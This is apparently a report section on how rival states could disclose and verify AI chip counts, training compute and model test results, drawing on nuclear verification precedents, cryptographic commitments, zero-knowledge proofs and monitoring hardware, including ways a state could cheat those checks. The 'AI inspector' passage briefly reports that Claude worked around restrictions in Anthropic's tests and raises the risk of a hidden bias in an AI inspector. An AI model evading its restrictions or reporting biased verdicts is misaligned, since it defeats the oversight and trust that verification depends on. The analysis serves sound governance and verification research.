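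In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), an official said that intelligence agencies had answered increasingly specific questions until there was very high confidence that releasing the total number of warheads would not help anyone build a bomb. He denied that the agencies had resisted. The Pentagon still withheld the types of warhead, how many were active, and how many were in Europe. Outside analysts at the Federation of American Scientists had already estimated the total at 5,200, less than 2% too high, according to the federation's *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* (2019).

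Publication since then has been erratic. The government released totals for several years, but the Trump administration refused to release the 2018 figure, without giving a reason, and then withheld the 2019 and 2020 figures too. The Biden administration published a total in 2021, stopped, and published again in July 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, the stockpile stood at 3,748 warheads in September 2023. It had been 3,822 in 2017 and 3,750 in 2020, so the secrecy hid only a small change, but foreign analysts could not be sure of that until 2024. A state that wants credit for keeping a number stable therefore has to publish it on schedule.

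The 2024 release was most informative about retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Federation had estimated 1,336, and the government reported about 2,000.

### Totals, ranges, thresholds and delays

*Stockpile declarations* (Fetter, 2003) describes four levels of detail for nuclear declarations: national totals, totals by type and status, inventories for each facility, and a list of every item. Fetter warns that even a national total can invite an attack. For AI, suppose a state declares one million H100-equivalents, and its rival has already located sites holding 950,000. Before the declaration, the rival had to worry about a hidden reserve. Now it knows that destroying those sites would leave the state with only 5% of its chips. Totals can also accelerate competition. Fetter thought that declarations by India and Pakistan might create public pressure for nuclear superiority.

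A state can hide an exact number by declaring a range. Fetter suggests that a state unsure of its plutonium stock could declare 95 to 105 tonnes. A state with 1,080,000 chips could likewise declare between 1 and 1.25 million. It should choose from bands fixed in advance, because if it centers a range on the true figure, the midpoint reveals that figure. A worried rival, however, will plan for 1.25 million. The state could also cheat by adding another 150,000 chips, and its declaration would still be true.

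The state could instead say only that it has fewer than 1.5 million. As with evaluation thresholds, silence the following year would suggest that it had reached that number. The rival also must not be able to choose the thresholds freely, because each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, and 20 answers are enough to find an exact count among a million.

Delayed disclosure works well for numbers that change slowly. The American stockpile shrank by two warheads between 2020 and 2023, so a three-year-old total would have been almost exactly right. China's declared computing power, however, grew about 2.5-fold in one year. At that rate, a rival that learns a state had one million chips a year ago may have to allow for 2.5 million today.

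Dates are better disclosed after a delay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) says that some operational secrets, such as launch dates, expire once the event has happened. The start date of a training run is similar.

### Adding random noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, protects individual records by adding random error to published statistics. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. A release method M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

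Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect what a reader learns. If ε is close to zero, each result is almost as likely with the record as without it.

Suppose each record is a data center, and a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular secret site exists. After one release, its estimate can rise no higher than e^ε / (1 + e^ε). To achieve this for a total, the state can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likelier than large ones and is equally likely to push the figure up or down. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one site can add to the total. If no site has more than 100,000 chips, the choice of ε has these effects:

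| ε | 95% of errors are smaller than | The rival's 50% estimate can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 million chips | 52% |
| 1 | 300,000 chips | 73% |
| 5 | 60,000 chips | 99% |

For a state with about a million chips, the middle setting is tolerable. The first makes the total useless, and the last does little to protect the site.

Noise works better for a census than for a count of AI chips, because one person changes a population count by only one. AI chips are far more concentrated. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million H100-equivalents to one site in Memphis, and hiding a site that large at ε = 1 would require errors of up to 3.3 million. It would make more sense to report the giant sites, which satellites have already found, and add noise only to the combined total for the small ones. If no small site has more than 10,000 chips, 95% of errors at ε = 1 are below 30,000.

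Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Four quarterly totals at ε = 1 each guarantee no more protection than a single release at ε = 4, which could raise the rival's estimate to 98%.

A rival also has to trust the state to draw the noise honestly. A state with 1.3 million chips could publish a total of one million and, if caught, blame the noise. At ε = 1 in the table's example, honest noise produces an undercount at least that large about once in 40 releases, so one such figure would be weak evidence of cheating.

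### Two totals and one new building

Suppose a state declares exactly 1,000,000 chips in March and 1,080,000 in September. Satellite images show that one new data center opened in between. A rival subtracts the first total from the second and concludes that the new center holds 80,000 chips, although the state never published a figure for any site.

The rival can then estimate how efficient the chips are. If the cooling equipment implies 100 megawatts of power for computing, the site has 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimates work out at about 840 for Google's site in Omaha and 480 for Huawei's at Horinger, so the rival has learned that the state's newest chips are nearly as efficient as Google's.

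The subtraction is correct only if nothing else changed. If the state also scrapped 30,000 old chips, the new building holds 110,000. But a state should not count on its rival overlooking the scrapped chips.

Rounding each total to the nearest 50,000 would give 1,000,000 and 1,100,000, so a reader could infer only that the new site holds between 50,000 and 150,000 chips. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 100,000 to each total would hide the site's size more thoroughly, because the difference between the totals would have a standard deviation of 200,000. But a rival that fears a rapid build-up wants to know about this kind of increase, and hiding the site's size this way would also hide a secret purchase of 80,000 chips.

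The state could also publish a new total only after several sites have opened. Statistical offices follow a similar rule when they withhold figures that cover only one or two firms. The rival could still divide the increase among the sites roughly in proportion to their cooling, but it would no longer get an exact count for any site.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Secrecy And Confusion*, the U.S. government kept secret even the number of warheads it dismantled each year, because that figure could help reveal the total number of warheads.

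### When harmless facts combine

An earlier American release shows how far a patient reader can get. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) has a table of warheads built and retired each year, with totals up to 1961. Each total follows from the one before. In 1961, for example:

18,638 + 5,162 built − 1,571 retired = 22,229

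After 1961 the table omits the totals but continues the other two columns. To protect newer weapons, its production figures cover only types that had since left service entirely. A reader who kept adding and subtracting would still have reached a total of 31,005 for 1967. The official figure, which was secret until 2010, was 31,255.

The precaution worked much better for recent years. The same method gives 8,664 warheads for 1989, when the United States actually had 22,217, because by then the missing types made up much of the stockpile. A reader in the 1990s could not have known exactly when the sum started to become inaccurate, but anyone could have calculated the peak by hand to within 1%.

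Officials also reveal numbers in conversation. Kristensen, in *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*, describes asking one to clarify a remark at a conference while the current total was secret. The official said the stockpile was about 85% below its peak. The peak was public, so this implied roughly 4,688 warheads, or between 4,532 and 4,845 if he had rounded to the nearest percentage point. The government later gave the 2013 total as 4,804.

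The U.S. Department of Energy partly anticipated this problem in its classification rules. Its *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997) notes that general knowledge about a material or process could be unclassified while its connection to a particular weapon was secret.

An AI program could make the same mistake through three separate offices. Suppose an industry ministry reports one million chips, a research agency says that 30% of them spent last year on large training runs, and a laboratory director mentions in an interview that there were two such runs. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilisation and the runs were equal in size, each used

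(300,000 × 365 / 2) chip-days × 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip-day ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Three separate releases can together reveal a figure that nobody announced. A rival could use that figure to judge the state's training methods, as analysts did with DeepSeek's V3. Three reviewers who each saw only their own release would probably have approved all three. To prevent this, one office would need to keep a list of everything that ministries, companies and contractors have released, and check each new figure against the whole list.

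### Sealing a record and opening it later

A commitment lets a state lock in the contents of a record now without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files that produce the same string. A state could use a commitment to seal its chip inventory.

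1. It writes one line for each site, with the location, the type of chip and the number.
2. It adds a long random number to each line and hashes the result. Without the random number, a rival that knew the location and chip type could try every count up to a million until a hash matched, which would take a computer about a second.
3. It hashes these results in pairs, then hashes the new results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. It publishes that hash.
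4. To open one line later, it reveals the line, the random number and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top. An inventory of 1,024 lines requires ten of these. The rival recalculates the final hash and compares it with the published one.

A state could seal a training log with one line for each day, and a year later open only the lines that give the dates and the total compute, keeping the rest secret. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do, which would also be suitable for sealing and partial disclosure.

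The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026 seem to concern public-key cryptography, which this procedure does not use. If a record must stay trustworthy for decades, the state could still publish hashes of it from two different functions, so that a flaw in one would not let the state swap the record.

When the hash matches, the rival knows that the opened line has not changed since the state sealed it. The line may have been false from the start, but the state had to choose any lie before knowing what the rival would later find out. If a defector reveals a secret site in June, the state cannot quietly add that site to its March inventory.

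The state must also publish only one hash per inventory, or it could seal ten versions and open whichever one suited it. Sealing carries a risk for honest states too, because a spy who steals the inventory and its random numbers can prove to any buyer that the copy is genuine.

### True, complete, or neither

Fetter proposed something similar for nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia would exchange encrypted lists of every warhead, then release keys in stages, first for the totals and later for a random sample of items that inspectors could check. If a fraction F of the entries is false, a sample of n entries from a long list includes at least one of them with probability

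1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Inspectors could gain a lot of confidence in a list of chips while most of it stayed sealed. If 10% of the entries were false, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including a false entry, and a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance. But if only 1% were false, a sample of 30 would have just a 26% chance of including one.

Sampling from a declared list cannot find items that were left off it. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking what a state has declared. Fetter notes that a single warhead without a valid tag would be unambiguous evidence of cheating. A chip not listed in a sealed inventory would be too, but inspectors would have to find it first.

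He thinks old records are more promising than surprise inspections. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency used records of past production to help confirm that the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. For AI, inspectors could compare the inventory with chipmakers' deliveries, electricity bills and repair logs. If a state sealed such records every month, it would have to keep a false history consistent for years to deceive inspectors.

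Honest records also contain errors. In 1996 the United States disclosed that its books showed 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than it could find. Fetter says there was no evidence of theft and attributes the gap largely or entirely to poor measurements and record-keeping. By 2009 the gap had shrunk to 2.4 tonnes, after workers recovered some of the material while closing old plants. Fetter advises states to admit such discrepancies early, because a later correction looks suspicious. Chip inventories will have discrepancies too, since chips fail and shipments arrive late. A state should therefore be free to seal dated corrections beside the original record.

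Sampling works much less well when the state has published only a range. Suppose it declares between 1 million and 1.25 million chips and seals the exact inventory on the same day. Opening 30 lines lets the rival check 30 sites, but not the range, because the total depends on every line, including those the state most wants to hide. The state would have to open them all, or find a way to prove that the sealed numbers add up to a total within the range.

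## Proving a statement about a training run while keeping the data secret

A sealed training log shows that a state has not changed its account of a run, but a rival still has to read the log or take it on trust. Several techniques would let the rival check a claim about the run without doing either. For example, a state might want to prove that "this run used less than 10²⁷ FLOP and passed the agreed test" without handing over its weights, data or code. It would have to prove the compute total, the test result, and that the tested model came from that run. These proofs would not rule out a second run on undeclared chips.

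### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, because measuring how radiation passes through it reveals its design. Since the 1990s the usual solution has been an information barrier, a machine that takes the sensitive measurements, analyses them inside a closed box and shows only a green or red light. The host needs to know that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors that it really measures the object. Both are hard to verify with complex electronics, and harder because the machine usually stays with the host, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012).

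*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, proposed a method that never records the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the other side that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In the paper's illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, the chance that Bob left it unchecked would have been only one in ten.

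With warheads, neutron counts replace the marbles. The host secretly preloads sets of detectors with the complement of a genuine warhead's image, so that preload and image add up to the same count everywhere. The inspectors decide at the last moment which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If the object matches the reference warhead, the inspectors see only a uniform field of counts. A host with a fake has to guess which set the inspectors will use on it, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing the fake. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 95% after five rounds.

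Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested this on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). A matching pattern produced only random scatter around the expected count. Three of four altered patterns stood out clearly, and the fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline.

Researchers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, found two problems that also matter for AI. A failed comparison exposes part of the preload, and so part of the design, even if the only fault was a slight misalignment. The method also proves only that the objects are alike. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that without a trustworthy reference, all the objects could be identical empty containers. Inspectors can take a reference warhead from a deployed missile,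 but there is no equivalent for a training run. To check a run, they need evidence from the chips that did the work, or they have to repeat some of that work.

### Protected chips

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can attest which code it ran while keeping the data hidden. To prove the test result, both sides would first read the program that runs the test. The state would then load its weights into the environment, and the rival would load its questions. The chip would sign a statement giving the result, the program and a fingerprint of the weights, and the rival would see nothing else. The state would not see the questions, so it could not train on them or learn anything from a test about biological weapons.

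The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks companies and safety institutes could already use the technique at scale, since recent Nvidia chips support it. He is much less confident that it would protect state secrets. If the United States or China tried hard to break the current protections, he writes, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them". The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, also doubts that the technique is secure against every state. Both sides have to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, and for China that would usually be an American company. Whoever houses the chip also has physical access to it, and the protections do little against a skilled attacker with that access.

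Model size also limits the technique. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, current protected modes are typically unsuitable for training or running models whose weights take up several terabytes. The technique could therefore prove a test result for a medium-sized model today, but the state would have to do the whole training run in protected mode to prove the compute total.

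### Re-running parts of the log

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method for checking a training run afterwards. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Inspectors choose chips at random, and for each snapshot the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. The two sides then retrain short segments to check whether the transcript leads to those weights. Multiplying the number of steps by the compute per step gives the run's total compute, and the last checkpoint is the model that has to be tested.

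Suppose the run used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its log has 10,000 equal segments. Inspectors could check a random sample of 30, which, as with a chip inventory, would very probably reveal the falsification if a tenth of the log were false. Re-running those 30 segments at 40% of peak speed would take about 2,600 H100-equivalents a month. Dividing the log into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce that to 260 H100-equivalents, but the state would have to store 100,000 checkpoints instead of 10,000, which at 10 terabytes each would take up a million terabytes.

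*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed. At the end of each pass through the training data, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the checkpoints from that pass. A random number generated after the hash is published determines which segments the inspectors will check. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. A state could do the same every week of a long run.

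Even an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights, because AI chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *SciCheck* measures the discrepancy against how far the weights moved during the segment. A loose tolerance could let a false segment pass, while a strict one could reject an honest result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cause of the discrepancy by reproducing a graphics chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor.

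Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add a compact fingerprint of the weights to a signed log at every update and replay a few randomly chosen updates. This slowed training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion parameters. They designed the system to check claims in research papers. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which is too much to assume of an intelligence service.

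Re-running a segment of training exposes the real weights, code and data, so the rival can't do it on its own chips. Scher and Thiergart would use a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Harack suggests a neutral data center that the two sides guard jointly. The state's own chips would produce commitments during training, and the neutral center would later use them to check that the state had supplied the true data.

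The two sides would also have to agree on which compute counts towards the total. If another model wrote some of the training data, a log of this run alone would leave out the compute used to generate that data.

### Proofs that need no neutral building

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the rival would not have to trust a chip maker or a data center. The state would commit to its weights and data, rewrite every training step as equations, and prove that it knows values that satisfy them all. The rival could check the proof in seconds. If the equations described the whole run, their number would also put an upper limit on the compute that the run used.

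Such a proof is extremely slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, studied low-rank fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with little compute by training a small addition to it. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a 90-day run would take almost 250 years to prove on the same chips. AI chips get their speed from rough arithmetic on short numbers, but a proof needs exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers, and must account for every intermediate value. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuning step goes through 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

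A state could combine this with sampling, which would remove the need for the neutral data center. Proving 30 segments out of 100,000 means proving 0.03% of the run, which would take 27 days on the original chips at the same ratio. This is only a rough estimate, because full training of a far larger model may well take more computing to prove than fine-tuning.

The test result takes much less computation to prove, because the proof doesn't have to cover how the state trained the model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the state commits to its weights, the rival then chooses the questions, and the state proves the score. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 512 tokens. They timed the main operations separately and added up the results. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Proving the answers to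 a thousand questions of that length would take about a day and a half on one chip. However, the state sees the questions, and the proof covers only single passes through the model, whereas a serious hacking test may involve hours of work with tools. The rival also has to know the model's architecture, which may contain the algorithmic insight that the state wants to protect.

Proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes almost 15 minutes to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 2.5 tokens a second. A newer system, Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, though the conditions differ.

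Many provers for large models rely on elliptic curves, and the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026 may affect them. A state that could solve the underlying mathematical problem might be able to forge a proof. Provers based on hash functions don't use elliptic curves, so they would be safer for now.

### A counter on every chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put an extra processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how these processors could count FLOP. Each processor attaches a verifiable "receipt" to its results, recording how much computation went into them, and the next processor adds its own share. The finished weights carry a receipt for the whole run. The rival would see a signed statement that the total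 was below 10²⁷ FLOP and that the weights in the test carried that receipt. This method fits the claim better than the others do.

The proof then depends on the added processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that existing commercial designs won't be secure enough, because manufacturers hurry new chips to market and plan for weaker attackers. A rival would also worry about backdoors. People have long suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two blocs could design a processor from scratch together, justifying every choice to each other, or that each bloc could make its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. A state may also fear that the other side could use the added hardware to switch off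 that state's chips.

Inspectors would take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices were compromised, and more than a 99% chance if 5,000 were. This protects the compute total quite well, because a state would have to compromise a great many chips to hide much of a large run. It protects the weights less well, because one compromised device might be enough to steal a model, as Aarne and Petrie note.

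In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The UN board found no consensus among experts. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it would be impossible to use between states.

### Watching what leaves the building

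A draft design called the Glass Perimeter avoids shared chips. Every cable out of the data center passes through an optical splitter, which copies the light signal and contains no electronics. One copy goes to the rival's own computer inside the building. That computer may send out only hashes, and the state checks each message before it leaves. Later the rival picks a hash, and the state brings the matching input and the weights to a sealed room, where each side's computer repeats the calculation. The rival's computer reports only whether the result matched and whether the agreement allowed the calculation. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the rival can be 95% sure that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules.

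*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a similar "Secure Gateway Device" that records traffic for later checking. Both designs suit the test, where every answer has a clear input and output. They help much less with the compute total, because most of the data in a training run never leaves the building. The inspectors would have to re-run training from the last checkpoint, as in Shavit's method. Some newer training methods divide the chips into groups that exchange results only occasionally, so inspectors might be able to check one group at a time.

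A power meter gives a less precise bound on computation. Google's site in Omaha, with about 199,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days at 100% utilisation, but would need 145 days at 40%. If a meter showed 130 days at full power, the total could be 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below a limit of 10²⁷, or more than twice that limit. A meter could still expose a gross lie, such as a large run at a site that the state had declared idle.

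### An AI inspector

An AI inspector would read the code, the log and the data inside the neutral center and return only a verdict. The two sides would then erase the AI, which removes what it learned in a way that isn't possible with a human inspector. The AI could also judge matters that a simple program can't, such as whether the state really tried to get the best out of its model during the test. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system both sides trust could check such complex properties without revealing secrets, but they say this depends on favorable developments in the technology.

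Some of those developments have happened, since AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code and are good at analysing it. Trusting an AI inspector is harder. Claude had worked around restrictions in Anthropic's tests, so neither government could assume that an inspector would follow its instructions. Neither could rule out a hidden bias towards the country that trained it, and the inspector would be reading material written by the side under inspection. It would be safer if the AI only picked out suspicious segments of the log for the two sides to re-run. A biased inspector could still waste time or miss something, but it could not decide by itself whether a side had complied.

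### What a verdict gives away

The rival learns little beyond the claim if the model passes the test, but a failure reveals that the model has a dangerous ability, much as a failed comparison reveals part of a warhead's design. The state should therefore run the test privately before it agrees to a formal one, although a rival that knows this will interpret a refusal as a failure.

Separate marks for a thousand questions could reveal a model's strengths quite precisely, so only the overall result should leave the room. The state also needs a way to check that the hidden questions stick to the agreed subject. The rival could commit to a large pool of questions, the state could open a random tenth of them, and the test could use the rest. This is Bob's check of the buckets with the roles reversed. A rival whose questions are valuable secrets would have to give up a tenth of them each time.

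The limit stated in the claim also reveals information. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment in which inspectors can infer the combined mass of the object and a filter that disguises it, which gives them an upper bound on the object's mass. A filter with 1 or 2 kilograms of plutonium makes that bound too loose to be useful. Similarly, a state that used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could hide how efficient its methods are by stating a limit of 10²⁷, but its rival would then have to prepare for a run about three times as large.

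A power trace shows when a run started, paused and resumed. Combined with a chip count and the finished model's scores, it could help a rival work out how efficient the state's methods are, as analysts did for DeepSeek. A meter that released only a monthly total would reveal much less. At the AViD workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on using power measurements to identify broad types of computation without exposing secrets.

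The two governments could jointly write the program that reads the secret data, build it separately from the same source code and compare hashes of the results. Harack argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can examine every byte of it and confirm that it passes on nothing extra. Such a check is realistic for a short program that adds up training steps and compares the sum with 10²⁷, but much harder for all the software and chips that the program runs on. Workshop participants hoped that cheaper formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program or chip design meets its specification, would make it possible to check more of the system.

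### How close these methods are to use

| Method | What it could prove | What the rival sees | What has to be trusted | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The test result | The result and a fingerprint of the weights | The chip's designer and its keys | On sale, but too weak against major powers |
| Re-running segments | The compute and the final weights | Whether the samples matched | The neutral data center | Prototypes for small models |
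| Zero-knowledge proof | The test result, and in theory the compute | The proof and the architecture | The mathematics and the software | Usable for small tests, far too slow for a whole run |
| FlexHEG | The compute, and which weights it produced | A signed total | The added processor and its enclosure | In development |
| Optical splitters | Which model gave the test answers | Hashes and verdicts | Each side's own computer and the sealed room | A draft design |
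| Power meter | A loose limit on compute | Energy use | The meter | Early measurements |
| AI inspector | Either half, less rigorously | A verdict | The inspector's honesty | An idea |

Proofs about finished models are more developed than proofs about training. The workshop treated proving which model is running as practical with current methods, and Anthropic has promised a prototype. The workshop still listed evidence of how much compute a training run used as future research.

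An Oxford-led team reached a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). They judged that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. They assumed that algorithms would improve quickly, that small sites could train large models together, and that even secret military uses might fall under the rules. If those assumptions are too pessimistic, the work could be easier, but it would still require specialised monitoring hardware in the data centers and a center that both sides had verified.

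Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, national intelligence, and interviews with staff. It will probably remain possible to get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done. The human layers need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

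Physical inspections are ready now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though they are labour-intensive and can't monitor a site continuously. To support the claim in early 2027, a state could let inspectors count the chips at the declared site and interview engineers about the run. The chip count and the run's dates would put an upper limit on the compute it could have used. The state could also seal its training log now and keep the checkpoints and data, so that a neutral data center, once one exists, could re-run parts of the training. The rival would have to wait years for that check, and the model would probably be obsolete by then, but a state that had lied would know that the evidence still existed.
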